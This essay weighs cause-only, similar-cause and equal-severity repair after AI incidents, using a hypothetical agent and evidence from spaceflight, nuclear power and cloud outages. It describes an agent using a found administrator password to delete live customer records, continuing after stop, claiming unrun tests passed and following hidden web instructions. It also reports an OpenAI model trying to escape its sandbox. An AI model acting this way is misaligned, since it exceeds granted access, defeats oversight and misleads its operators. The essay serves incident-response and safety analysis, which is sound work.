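# How much to fix after an AI incident: the cause alone, or every known issue that looked as serious beforehand

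## The choice after an AI failure

When an AI system causes harm, or does something its developer had ruled out, the developer has to stop the damage and then decide what to change so that the system fails less often. It is hard to decide how much to change because the developer usually knows of several weaknesses. Testers, users and the company's own engineers keep finding them, and many stay on a list for months without hurting anyone. After a failure, the developer can fix only the weakness that caused it, or it can treat the failure as a reason to fix others too, in which case it has to choose which ones.

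An invented case will help. A lab runs an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and gives it ordinary engineering work inside the company. The lab's tracker holds ten known issues with the agent, and staff have rated all ten equally serious:

1. It uses passwords it comes across in files.
2. It follows instructions hidden in web pages.
3. It sometimes keeps working after a user presses stop.
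4. It overwrites files without making a backup.
5. It reports that tests passed when it never ran them.
6. It acts through browser sessions that a user left logged in.
7. It uploads internal documents to outside conversion services.
8. It takes a message from another agent as approval.
9. It installs software packages without checking their origin.
10. It runs overnight with no monitor on it.

None of the ten issues has done any harm so far, but then issue 1 causes an incident. One night the agent gets stuck on a database job, finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it and deletes live customer records. By morning the lab has restored most of the records, but issues 2 to 10 remain unfixed.

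### Incidents, near misses and two kinds of severity

An *incident* here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a remaining safeguard worked. The two categories overlap. If the password had opened only a test copy of the database, the lab would have had a near miss, and arguably also an incident, because the agent still used a password it should not have used.

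Published definitions disagree about where a near miss ends and an incident begins. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and consider the boundary an open problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm". California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, even if nobody has been harmed. The boundary matters a good deal for who must report what, but less for how much to fix, because a lab that learns of a near miss is looking at the same ten issues.

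A *known issue* is a weakness the developer had recorded before the incident, whether or not it had caused harm. Its *ex ante severity* is its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could do, as estimated before the incident. An issue with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage is as severe by this measure as one with a 10% chance of causing $1 million, because both come to $100,000. *Outcome severity* is how much harm the incident did.

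The two measures can easily differ. The outcome severity was high on the night the agent acted on the live database, but it would have been close to zero if the agent had done the same thing to a test copy. A lab that sized its repair by the outcome would do a great deal in the first case and almost nothing in the second, even though it would have learned the same thing about its agent.

### Stopping the damage and repairing the system

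*Remediation* means the lasting changes a developer makes after an incident, as distinct from the immediate work of containing it. Microsoft's guidance on AI incident response splits the work into stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, turn on filters and restrict access. Over the first day, they extend those blocks to related variants. Fixing the problem at its source, for example by adjusting the model or updating a classifier (a program that flags harmful content), takes days or weeks. Microsoft treats lists of blocked inputs as a triage tool and warns against relying on them as a lasting solution.

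In the example, the lab would cancel the stolen password within the hour and spend the day searching for other passwords in files the agent can read. Remediation would come only after that, and would mean retraining the agent or changing how the company stores its passwords.

The lab might also impose an *interim measure*, a temporary restriction that holds until lasting fixes are in place. This can make a repair look larger than it is. Suppose the lab switches the agent off for a week, during which none of the ten issues can cause harm. If the lab then switches it back on with only issue 1 fixed, the other nine risks return unchanged.

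Developers usually decide on lasting changes in a *postmortem*, a written review that explains an incident and lists what to change. Postmortems are well established in software. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, describes a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the staff's response, its root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. Google's teams agree in advance on what triggers one, such as any data loss or a monitoring failure that left a person to discover the problem. Senior engineers then review the draft and may ask whether it traces the root cause deeply enough.

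A postmortem of this kind would obviously cover issue 1. If the reviewers push for a deeper cause, they may well also consider issues 6 and 8, where the agent also acts on access that nobody meant to give it. They have no particular reason to consider issue 5, the tests that never ran, because fixing it would not prevent another database deletion. Google pools its postmortems to look for themes across products, but these cover only things that have already gone wrong.

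### Three sizes of repair

*Cause-only repair* fixes only what caused the incident. The lab removes passwords from the files the agent can read, trains the agent not to use any it still finds, and closes issue 1.

*Similar-cause repair* also fixes issues that share the incident's mechanism or underlying cause. The agent plausibly deleted the records because it treats any access it can get as permitted. Issues 6 and 8 come from the same tendency, so the lab repairs three issues.

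*Equal-severity repair* fixes every known issue that looked at least as serious beforehand as the one that failed. Staff had rated all ten issues equally severe, so the lab repairs all ten, including some unrelated to passwords or permissions. The argument for repairing so many is based on probability, since nothing on the tracker before that night indicated that issue 1 would be the one to fail.

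These can be ranked as small, medium and large for the ten issues, but not in general, because similar-cause repair selects issues by their mechanism and equal-severity repair selects them by the size of the risk. Suppose the tracker also holds 200 issues that staff have rated minor, and one of them is that the agent can read colleagues' calendars through shared links they forgot to close. This is the same habit again, so a similar-cause repair would include it despite its minor rating. An equal-severity repair would leave it out and fix the unrun tests.

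A similar-cause repair might take only one change to the agent's training. Teaching it to ask before using access nobody gave it, for example, might deal with issues 1, 6 and 8 together. An equal-severity repair is likely to mean several separate projects run by different teams, because problems such as a missing backup and an unmonitored night shift have no common fix. The lab also draws a different lesson from the incident in each case. With a similar-cause repair, it treats the incident as evidence about how the agent behaves, while with an equal-severity repair it treats the incident as evidence that the lab itself may have been wrong to tolerate risks of that size.

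### The narrow patch as the default

Critics of AI companies say the companies usually choose the smallest of these options. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, makes this complaint about OpenAI. The company had trained an internal model to keep working for long stretches without giving up, and then found it trying to get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it ran. OpenAI took the model offline, added monitoring that can pause a session, improved how well the model retains its instructions, and put it back into internal use. The author credits OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but objects that the model still puts finishing its task ahead of respecting its limits, so a smarter successor will find new ways out. The author thinks developing in small steps can work if each step exposes the underlying problem, but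 that a company that uses them to "patch the marginal issue over and over" is creating problems for later.

This is an argument for a deeper repair of the mechanism that caused the failure, not for fixing unrelated problems that had the same rating, such as issue 5.

Nobody seems to have measured how often organisations fix only the cause of an AI failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents and sorted the responses that the press had reported, such as restrictions, lawsuits or denials. In arguing for a taxonomy, they describe organisations as stuck in a "reactive posture", dealing with failures as they arise, but this is not a result of the count. They did not check whether the organisations carried out the responses or whether the failures came back.

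In AI, the narrow patch may also not be both narrow and reliable. Microsoft's security team points out that responders to an ordinary software failure can replay it. The same input gives the same bad output, so they can fix the defect and replay the input to prove the fix. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. If the lab reruns the database job and the agent leaves the password alone, that is some evidence that issue 1 is fixed, but weaker evidence than the same test would give for ordinary software.

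### Where the failed issue stood on the list

So far, the failure has come from an issue that the lab knew about, had rated serious and had not fixed. Equal-severity repair is clearest in this case because the lab already has a severity rating for that issue and a list of other known issues to compare it with.

The closest thing to a precedent comes from spaceflight. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA kept a list of critical items, components whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission. Flying with such an item required a waiver and a written rationale. The rationale for the solid rocket motor, whose joint seals failed on *Challenger*, dated from December 1982. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that this rationale cited successful firings and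 flights but left out the erosion of a seal on the second shuttle flight.

The presidential commission on the accident recommended a review of every item in the top criticality classes, not just the joint. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records that the agency rescinded all waivers for items whose failure could cause loss of vehicle, life or mission, so engineers had to argue each case again. This meant reviewing everything with an equally bad rating and repairing what the review showed needed repair, which is much less than repairing everything.

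Even so, the list became a problem. At the time of the accident, the two highest classes contained 2,369 items. By November 1987 NASA counted 4,686, partly because new ground rules required analysts to go down to individual components. NASA's managers tended to argue that all these items were equally catastrophic by definition and so deserved equal treatment. The National Research Council's committee thought equal treatment could harm safety by drawing senior attention away from the most likely and most threatening failures. It noted that items in the top class had failed 56 times on the orbiter in flight, never with the worst-case effect. It also cited nuclear power, where analysts can list several million sequences of events that lead to a core meltdown and find that five to ten of them account for 90% of the risk.

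The committee was right about that list, but NASA classed the items by the worst effect a failure could have, not by how serious they looked beforehand, which also depends on likelihood. Two items in the same class could therefore differ enormously in risk. In the summary of the same audit, the National Research Council recommended adding probability to the ratings and setting priorities among the top items. The objection therefore applies to a lab that labels issues "serious" only because they could be terrible, and much less to one that has also weighed likelihood. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advised NASA, credited the review with returning the shuttle to flight and clarifying its risks, but said the remaining risks still needed ranking.

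Suppose the failure came from a known issue that had been rated minor. For example, the agent might have found the administrator's password in a calendar entry it reached through one of those forgotten links. Taken literally, equal-severity repair would then cover all 210 entries on the tracker, since each is rated minor or worse, and the rule would no longer narrow down what to fix. If instead the calendar issue should have been rated serious from the start, the lab should use the corrected rating to decide what else to fix. It would repair the calendar issue and the original ten, and it would have good reason to recheck other ratings that the same people reached in the same way.

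The incident alone does not show which of these is true. If each of the 200 minor issues had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, the lab should expect about two such incidents a year even if every rating was correct. To find out, staff would have to check the reasoning behind the rating for evidence it missed, as the shuttle auditors did with the 1982 rationale.

Finally, the weakness may have been on nobody's list. It would then have no severity rating from before the failure, so equal-severity repair would have no rating to match other issues against. The lab can ask how it would have rated the weakness if someone had reported it the day before, though it would already know the damage when it answered. Similar-cause repair still works because it depends on the mechanism of the failure rather than a rating. The lab would also want to know why its testing missed the problem,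 which is a separate task from fixing the issues in its tracker. A real failure can involve both known and unknown problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both warning signs that an internal team had seen weeks earlier and software flaws that were unknown until the models exploited them.

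## What one failure reveals about the issues that did not fail

If the deletion of the records gives staff no reason to reassess the other nine issues, the lab has as much reason to fix those nine as it had to fix issue 1 before the incident. The argument for fixing all ten therefore depends on how much the lab should learn from a single failure.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes Surfing Complexity, a blog about software system failures, takes an extreme position on this. In *The danger of overreaction* (January 2025), he argued that a recent incident, however severe, "does not improve your ability to predict the future". After a bad incident, people feel that the same thing is about to happen again. He complains that colleagues who normally insist on data then extrapolate from a single point and neglect all the other risks.

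He also warns that a repair can create new risks, and his main example is forest fires. In 1988 the US Park Service let several lightning fires burn in Yellowstone, and they consumed over a million acres. The public was furious, and the government suspended its natural-fire programmes in parks and wilderness areas until managers had written new plans. But putting out every fire lets fuel build up for a larger one.

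Hochstein's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) argues that software is always full of weaknesses, each of which causes an outage only when it combines with something else. He writes that engineers follow an unspoken rule of thumb to fix whatever contributed to the latest outage, when they should ask whether that fix is worth more than the other work they could do. His *Labeling a root cause is predicting the future, poorly* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) adds that calling something the root cause means predicting that it will matter most in future incidents, which he thinks nobody can do. A reader objected that engineers should still weigh probability and impact, giving the example of a bug that affected only orders placed as the clocks changed and hardly mattered until the company expanded into more time zones.

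Hochstein thinks engineers will never have time to fix every weakness, so he is not arguing for fixing every issue that looked as serious beforehand. But if he is right about prediction, fixing only the cause is hard to defend, because the lab has no more reason to expect trouble from issue 1 than from issue 5.

### Ten unknown failure rates

A small calculation can test the claim, using invented numbers and a standard method from reliability engineering. Suppose each of the ten issues causes incidents at random, at its own steady yearly rate, and independently of the others. The lab doesn't know the rates and starts with the same belief about each one. A gamma distribution represents that belief by spreading probability over the possible values of a rate.

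Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the shape and scale of the curve. They can be read as if staff had already watched the issue for *b* years and counted *a* failures. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses this interpretation for reactors. The staff's best estimate of the rate is *a/b* failures a year, and a larger *b* means they are more confident in it.

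Now the lab watches all ten issues for one more year. Issue 1 fails once and the others do not fail. The lab adds the new year and the new failure to its totals:

- issue 1 has an expected rate of (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 1);
- each of the other issues has an expected rate of *a*/(*b* + 1).

If every incident does the same harm, cause-only repair removes issue 1's share of the total harm. With *n* issues, that share is (*a* + 1)/(*na* + 1), since *b* + 1 cancels out. Equal-severity repair removes all of the harm if every fix works.

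In all three cases below, staff's initial best estimate was that each of the ten issues would cause 0.1 failures a year, or one a year in total. The cases differ only in how sure staff were of that estimate.

| Belief before the incident | Issue 1's expected rate afterwards | Each other issue's expected rate | Share removed by cause-only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (*a* = 10, *b* = 100) | 0.109 | 0.099 | 11% |
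| Moderate (*a* = 1, *b* = 10) | 0.182 | 0.091 | 18% |
| Weak (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 1) | 0.550 | 0.050 | 55% |

Confident staff are about 90% sure that each issue's rate lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so they think the ten issues differ little. One failure barely changes their view, and Hochstein is nearly right. If the lab fixes only issue 1, 89% of the expected incidents remain.

The weak belief has the same average but allows incident rates to vary widely between issues. Under it, about two-thirds of issues would cause less than one incident a century, and about 6% would cause more than one every two years. An issue that fails in its first year of observation is far more likely than the others to be one of the few dangerous ones, so fixing it alone removes more than half of the expected incidents.

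Taken literally, Hochstein's claim is wrong in all three cases, because the issue that failed has a higher expected rate than the others, by a factor of 1.1, 2 or 11. The size of that factor is what matters in practice. A lab that rated its issues carefully has a stronger reason to repair all ten, while a lab that guessed should pay more attention to which one failed. Even the lab that guessed can't ignore the other nine, which it should expect to cause 0.45 incidents a year in total.

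The result depends so heavily on the starting belief that a lab should be wary of reporting a single percentage. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) addresses the same problem in robots. Engineers modify a robot after each major failure, so they never collect a long record of any one kind of failure. The paper's method needs only partial prior knowledge and calculates the lowest and highest rates consistent with it. A lab could likewise report that fixing only the cause would remove between 11% and 55% of the risk.

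### How unequal real faults are

Evidence from ordinary software favours the uneven list, in which some faults contribute more to failures than others. Early models of software reliability assumed that every fault contributed equally to the failure rate. *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) rejected this assumption. In its model, the faults that contribute most tend to cause failures first, so engineers fix them first, and early fixes improve reliability more than later ones.

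Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) reproduces figures from a large database of problem reports on IBM systems. The faults in nine products are grouped into eight classes by how long each fault would take to appear. Around a third are in the rarest class, where a fault would appear about once in 5,000 years. At most 1.1% of any product's faults are in the most active class, where the average wait is 19 months.

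These figures make cause-only repair look much better. Suppose ten faults are picked at random from one of the nine products, and one of them fails early on. A rough calculation from the IBM figures suggests that fixing only that fault would remove between 60% and 78% of the failures expected from the ten, depending on the product.

But the lab's staff separated these ten issues from 200 others because the ten looked similarly serious. If staff can tell a fault that will appear every 19 months from one that will appear every 5,000 years, the ten should be much more alike than ten random IBM faults. If they can't, the equal ratings are little evidence that the issues are alike, and the lab is close to the weak case in the table.

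Records of cloud outages test Hochstein's claim more directly. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers 653 incidents from one year of a Microsoft email service. Only 163, or 25%, had a new category of root cause. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. One kind, in which a customer's invalid setting left messages stuck in a queue, happened 11 times in 15 days. At this service, an incident was a good guide to which incidents would happen soon after.

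That does not mean the other risks were small. Chen and colleagues suggest that some incidents came back because engineers had not resolved the cause the first time. This is a reason to repair issue 1 properly, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk that remains after the repair. Some of their categories are also broad. Fifteen incidents are labelled "CodeRegression" and attributed to a bug in the code, but each could have been caused by a different bug.

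Close repeats are less common under a stricter measure of similarity. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored how relevant past incidents were to current ones and found a very close match for 18.8%. Another 10.7% resembled nothing in the record, and the remaining 70% or so fell in between. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) examined about 2,000 investigations at Salesforce, a business software company, and found that repeated incidents were about as severe as new ones and took about as long to resolve.

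The lab needs evidence other than failures to learn about the nine issues that haven't failed. One source is precursors, the warning signs and near misses that come before an accident. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes how much they changed risk estimates for the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Her study after the *Challenger* accident covered the first 33 flights and put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk.

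NASA thought the estimate was too high and had a contractor redo it. Paté-Cornell had used weakly bonded tiles as the warning sign, but the contractor counted tiles that came off in flight. The shuttles had lost only one tile in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After they lost two more tiles, it rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Weakly bonded tiles were the better warning sign because maintenance crews could find them before they came off.

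The lab could similarly use the agent's logs to count how often the agent picked up a stray password without using it to do damage, or claimed that tests had passed when it had not run them. If the lab finds hundreds of these events, it can estimate how often each kind of behaviour occurs, although it must still judge how often that behaviour would lead to harm. This would move the lab from the weak case towards the confident one without waiting for nine more incidents.

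### When the issues share a safeguard

So far, the other nine issues have looked slightly safer after issue 1 failed, because they got through the year without failing. This conclusion assumes that the issues are independent, and it can be badly wrong if all ten depend on the same protection.

Suppose the lab relies on one filter to stop the agent's dangerous actions, whichever issue they come from. Each issue causes 0.01 incidents a year if the filter works well and 0.05 if it works badly. The lab is 90% confident that the filter works well, so it expects 0.014 incidents a year from each issue and about one every seven years from the whole list.

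Then the agent deletes the records. The chance of exactly one incident in a year is about 9% with a good filter and 30% with a bad one. Weighting these by the lab's earlier confidence gives 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 for the good filter and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for the bad one. The chance that the filter is bad is now 0.030/(0.030 + 0.081), or about 27%, up from 10%. The expected rate for every issue, including those that caused no incident, rises from 0.014 to about 0.021.

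Fixing only the cause now looks like a poor choice. Even after a perfect fix to issue 1, the lab should expect 0.19 incidents a year from the other nine, more than the 0.14 it expected from all ten before the incident. A better filter might reduce all ten risks at once.

The chance that the filter is bad rises because the incident was unexpected. If the two possible rates were ten times higher, at 0.1 and 0.5, the lab would have expected 1.4 incidents in the year. A single incident would then be fewer than expected, and the chance that the filter is bad would fall from 10% to about 1%.

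Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how far the 2011 Fukushima accident should raise the estimated rate of core meltdowns worldwide, and the answer depended heavily on the model's assumptions. Their data held ten accidents since the 1950s, with the three meltdowns at Fukushima counted as one. Models that treat accidents as independent, with a constant rate, raised the estimate by about 8%. A model that allowed for steady improvements in safety more than tripled it. When they also dropped the assumption of independence and gave recent accidents more weight, the estimate rose about 44-fold according to the figures in their results, although their abstract gives a factor of ten.

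A statistical test rejects independence between accidents, and the proposed explanation is plausible. The operator and the regulator had ignored evidence about tsunamis, and other countries may also have reactors in hazardous places under weak supervision. The size of the jump in estimated risk is less convincing, because it comes partly from how the model discounts the past. At the fitted setting, an accident loses about a fifth of its weight each year. The previous meltdown, in 1989, therefore counted for only about 1% by 2011, and almost any new accident would have looked alarming after such a long quiet period.

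The later version of the paper, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), reports that independence no longer holds once the data include less serious accidents as well as major disasters. A lab that wants to know whether its issues share a weakness should probably look at its minor incidents too.

The lab's situation is probably somewhere between ten separate rates and one shared filter. Statisticians handle this with a hierarchical model, in which each issue has its own rate but the lab is also unsure how high the rates are in general. One failure then changes the estimate for issue 1 a lot and the estimates for the others a little. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies such a model to the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident and precursor data, and reports more consistent results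 than the conventional method.

A broken filter could also let several issues cause harm on the same night, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Neither calculation allows for this. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) estimates how many components are likely to fail together by combining a prior guess with counts from past failures. A lab with a new agent would have almost no past failures to count, so its estimate would be little more than the prior guess.

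### Unequal harm, missing issues and bad fixes

The table assumes that every incident does equal harm, but a rare disaster can have the same severity rating as a frequent nuisance. The formula still works if staff have the same amount of evidence about each issue (the same *b*) and *a* describes the issue that failed. With *b* = 10, fixing issue 1 removes 18% of the expected harm if staff had expected it to fail once in ten years, and 55% if they had expected it to fail once a century but do ten times the damage. The second figure is higher because a failure in the first year strongly suggests that the issue was never that rare.

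The tracker may also be incomplete. If unlisted weaknesses cause as many incidents as the ten known issues, equal-severity repair removes half of the total risk instead of all of it. In the confident case, cause-only repair removes about 5% instead of 11%. Equal-severity repair still removes far more, but the lab might do better to spend some of the effort looking for unlisted weaknesses. These would have been a significant concern at the Microsoft email service, where one incident in four had a new category of cause.

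Fixes do not always work. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that each attempt to fix a fault succeeds with probability *p*. The fault will then cause 1/*p* failures on average before it is gone, or two if each attempt has an even chance of working. If operators stop using the system after each failure until the attempt is finished, the average does not exceed this, however often the fault would otherwise cause failures.

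This is a reasonable argument for fixing only the cause. If every fix worked, a lab that fixed each issue only after it failed would have at most ten incidents in total from its ten issues. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an incident does. In Bishop's aircraft example, only one dangerous software failure in a thousand leads to an accident, because pilots and backup systems catch the rest. A fault whose fixes work 10% of the time would cause, on average, ten failures but only 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet, or about twice that if each repair took three months. A lab whose agent can delete live customer records can tolerate far fewer failures.

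Bishop also assumes that a fix adds no new faults. Littlewood considers this assumption a serious problem for safety-critical software, because there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix could do and earlier performance is no evidence about the latest change. He suggests the cautious approach of treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. A fix can also move a problem elsewhere. If the lab stops its agent from using stray passwords, the agent may finish the same database job through a browser session that someone left open (issue 6).

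Equal-severity repair carries more of this risk because it involves more changes. Suppose each fix works but introduces new problems that cause an average of 0.06 incidents a year. In the confident case, fixing one of the other nine issues removes 0.099 incidents a year, so the lab still gains, not counting the engineers' time. In the weak case, the fix removes only 0.05, and the lab would be safer leaving that issue alone.

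## Judging how serious an issue looked beforehand

Equal-severity repair compares the other issues with issue 1, which caused the incident, so the lab needs to know how serious issue 1 looked beforehand. If nobody wrote down a rating, or managers no longer trust the one on file, staff have to reconstruct the rating when they already know what happened to the customer records.

If staff reconstruct a rating after an incident, it will probably be too high, and they will fix too few issues as a result. Suppose they originally expected each of the ten issues to cause an average of $100,000 of damage a year, which for issue 1 meant a 10% chance of $1 million of damage. After the incident, they remember having put that chance at 20%, which doubles issue 1's expected damage to $200,000. None of the other nine issues now seems to have looked as serious, so staff fix only issue 1 instead of all ten.

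### What people think they knew

The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. In its first experiment, 367 students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while the others also read a sentence, usually untrue, stating that one of the four outcomes had happened.

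In one group, students who didn't know the outcome gave Britain a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. The Gurkhas' average was 21% among students who didn't know the outcome and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the outcome's odds roughly doubled. The effect on the odds was strongest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which would include most AI incidents.

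Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and then tried to answer as if they hadn't, and the average gap fell only to 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' answers for it by 8.7 points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who thought Britain had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 out of 7, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In the lab, an old note that the agent had opened a password file would look like an obvious warning after the deletion, while a similar note about tests that weren't run would still look routine.

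FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these results. One from 2021, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed.

*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close-calls* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey asked 62 pilots to predict how three planned flights would end. Ten days later, they told the pilots what had happened and asked them to recall their predictions. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember giving that outcome a higher probability than they had. Engineers face much the same task when a lab asks them in a postmortem how risky issue 1 used to look.

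Fischhoff accepts that someone who has seen several nearly identical wars can learn from the next one. The lab can likewise raise its forecast for issue 1 after the incident, but it needs to keep that forecast separate from its record of what staff believed beforehand.

### Judging the decision by its result

Hindsight distorts estimates of probability, and outcome bias affects how people judge a decision even when they know the probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 American undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the patient survived and −0.05 when told he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

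The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

The students may have suspected that the physicians knew something more. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave another 40 people a series of gambles and told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

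This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people online and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The effect was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. One likely reason it was larger is that each participant saw only one ending, as people who review a real incident do. The 1988 students saw both, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

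Managers at the lab would probably say it was careless to leave issue 1 open. They may have postponed issues 2 to 10 at the same meeting and for the same reasons, but those decisions would still seem sensible because those issues haven't caused an incident. Equal-severity repair is meant to correct this inconsistency.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A lab reviewing its decision to postpone issue 1 would be in that position if it had kept no record of its reasons.

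### Near misses that look like successes

When luck prevents the harm, people tend to underrate the danger. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

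In one of the later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The same chance of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of it. This is a reason to ask raters for a probability instead of a word such as "serious", which can easily reflect how worried they feel.

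Walmsley and Gilbey found the same pattern among 142 pilots who read about flights that took off in doubtful weather. Dolan reports that the pilots judged someone who flew into cloud and got out safely about as favourably as someone who had an uneventful flight. They judged both more favourably than someone who took off in the same conditions and crashed.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for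 oil in deep water. In an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

Whether people treat a near miss as a warning often seems to depend on visible damage. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some people facing an imagined hurricane about earlier near misses. Those who heard about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard about one with obvious bad consequences. They were also less likely to do so than people who heard about no near miss, apparently because they had become more optimistic.

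An AI near miss often leaves no visible damage. If the agent had deleted a test copy of the database, the lab could have restored it in minutes and reported that no customer was affected. The lab could just as accurately have reported that the agent deleted every record it could reach, and that the password happened to open the test copy instead of the real database. The second report is more likely to get the other nine issues fixed.

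### Three methods that start from the risk

Several industries have methods for scoring an event by what it could have caused. The simplest comes from hospitals. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, published RCA2, a guide to investigating medical errors and acting on the findings. It tells hospitals to choose which events to investigate by their risk, not only by the harm they did.

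Staff first choose one of four levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic. For a close call, they rate the worst outcome that could reasonably have followed. They then choose one of four levels of probability, from "frequent" (several times a year) to "remote" (perhaps once in 5 to 30 years). A matrix turns the two choices into a score from 1 to 3, and a 3 calls for a full investigation. If a nurse notices just before an injection that the syringe holds the wrong drug, one that could have killed the patient, the event scores 3 even though the patient is unharmed.

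The method is quick and needs no statistics, but it is too coarse for deciding which AI issues are equally severe. In the guidance's sample matrix, every catastrophic event scores 3, however unlikely. A lab would end up with many issues tied at the top, much as NASA did with its critical items.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses actual probabilities. When its inspectors find that a plant operator has fallen short, analysts estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. They need a risk model of the plant, the equipment affected and the length of time the problem lasted. The output is a colour:

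- green for an increase below 1 in a million per year;
- white from there up to 1 in 100,000;
- yellow up to 1 in 10,000;
- red above that.

Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 per year, but 8 in 100,000 per year with a certain backup pump out of service. If the pump was broken for one month, the added chance of core damage is 6 in 100,000 divided by 12, or 5 in a million. The finding is white, and the plant gets extra inspections, even if nobody needed the pump during that month.

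The regulator's accident precursor programme applies similar models to events at plants. Analysts enter the equipment that failed as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure rate, including the backups that worked on the day. The result is the probability that the event would have led to core damage. Anything above 1 in a million counts as a precursor, and anything above 1 in 1,000 as a significant one. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the programme put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

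This approach would give the lab's incident the same score whether the agent deleted customer records or a test copy. Suppose one in four of the administrator passwords left in files opens a live database. The analysts would record that the agent took a password and used it, but would reset the chance of reaching live records to 25%, whichever database it opened.

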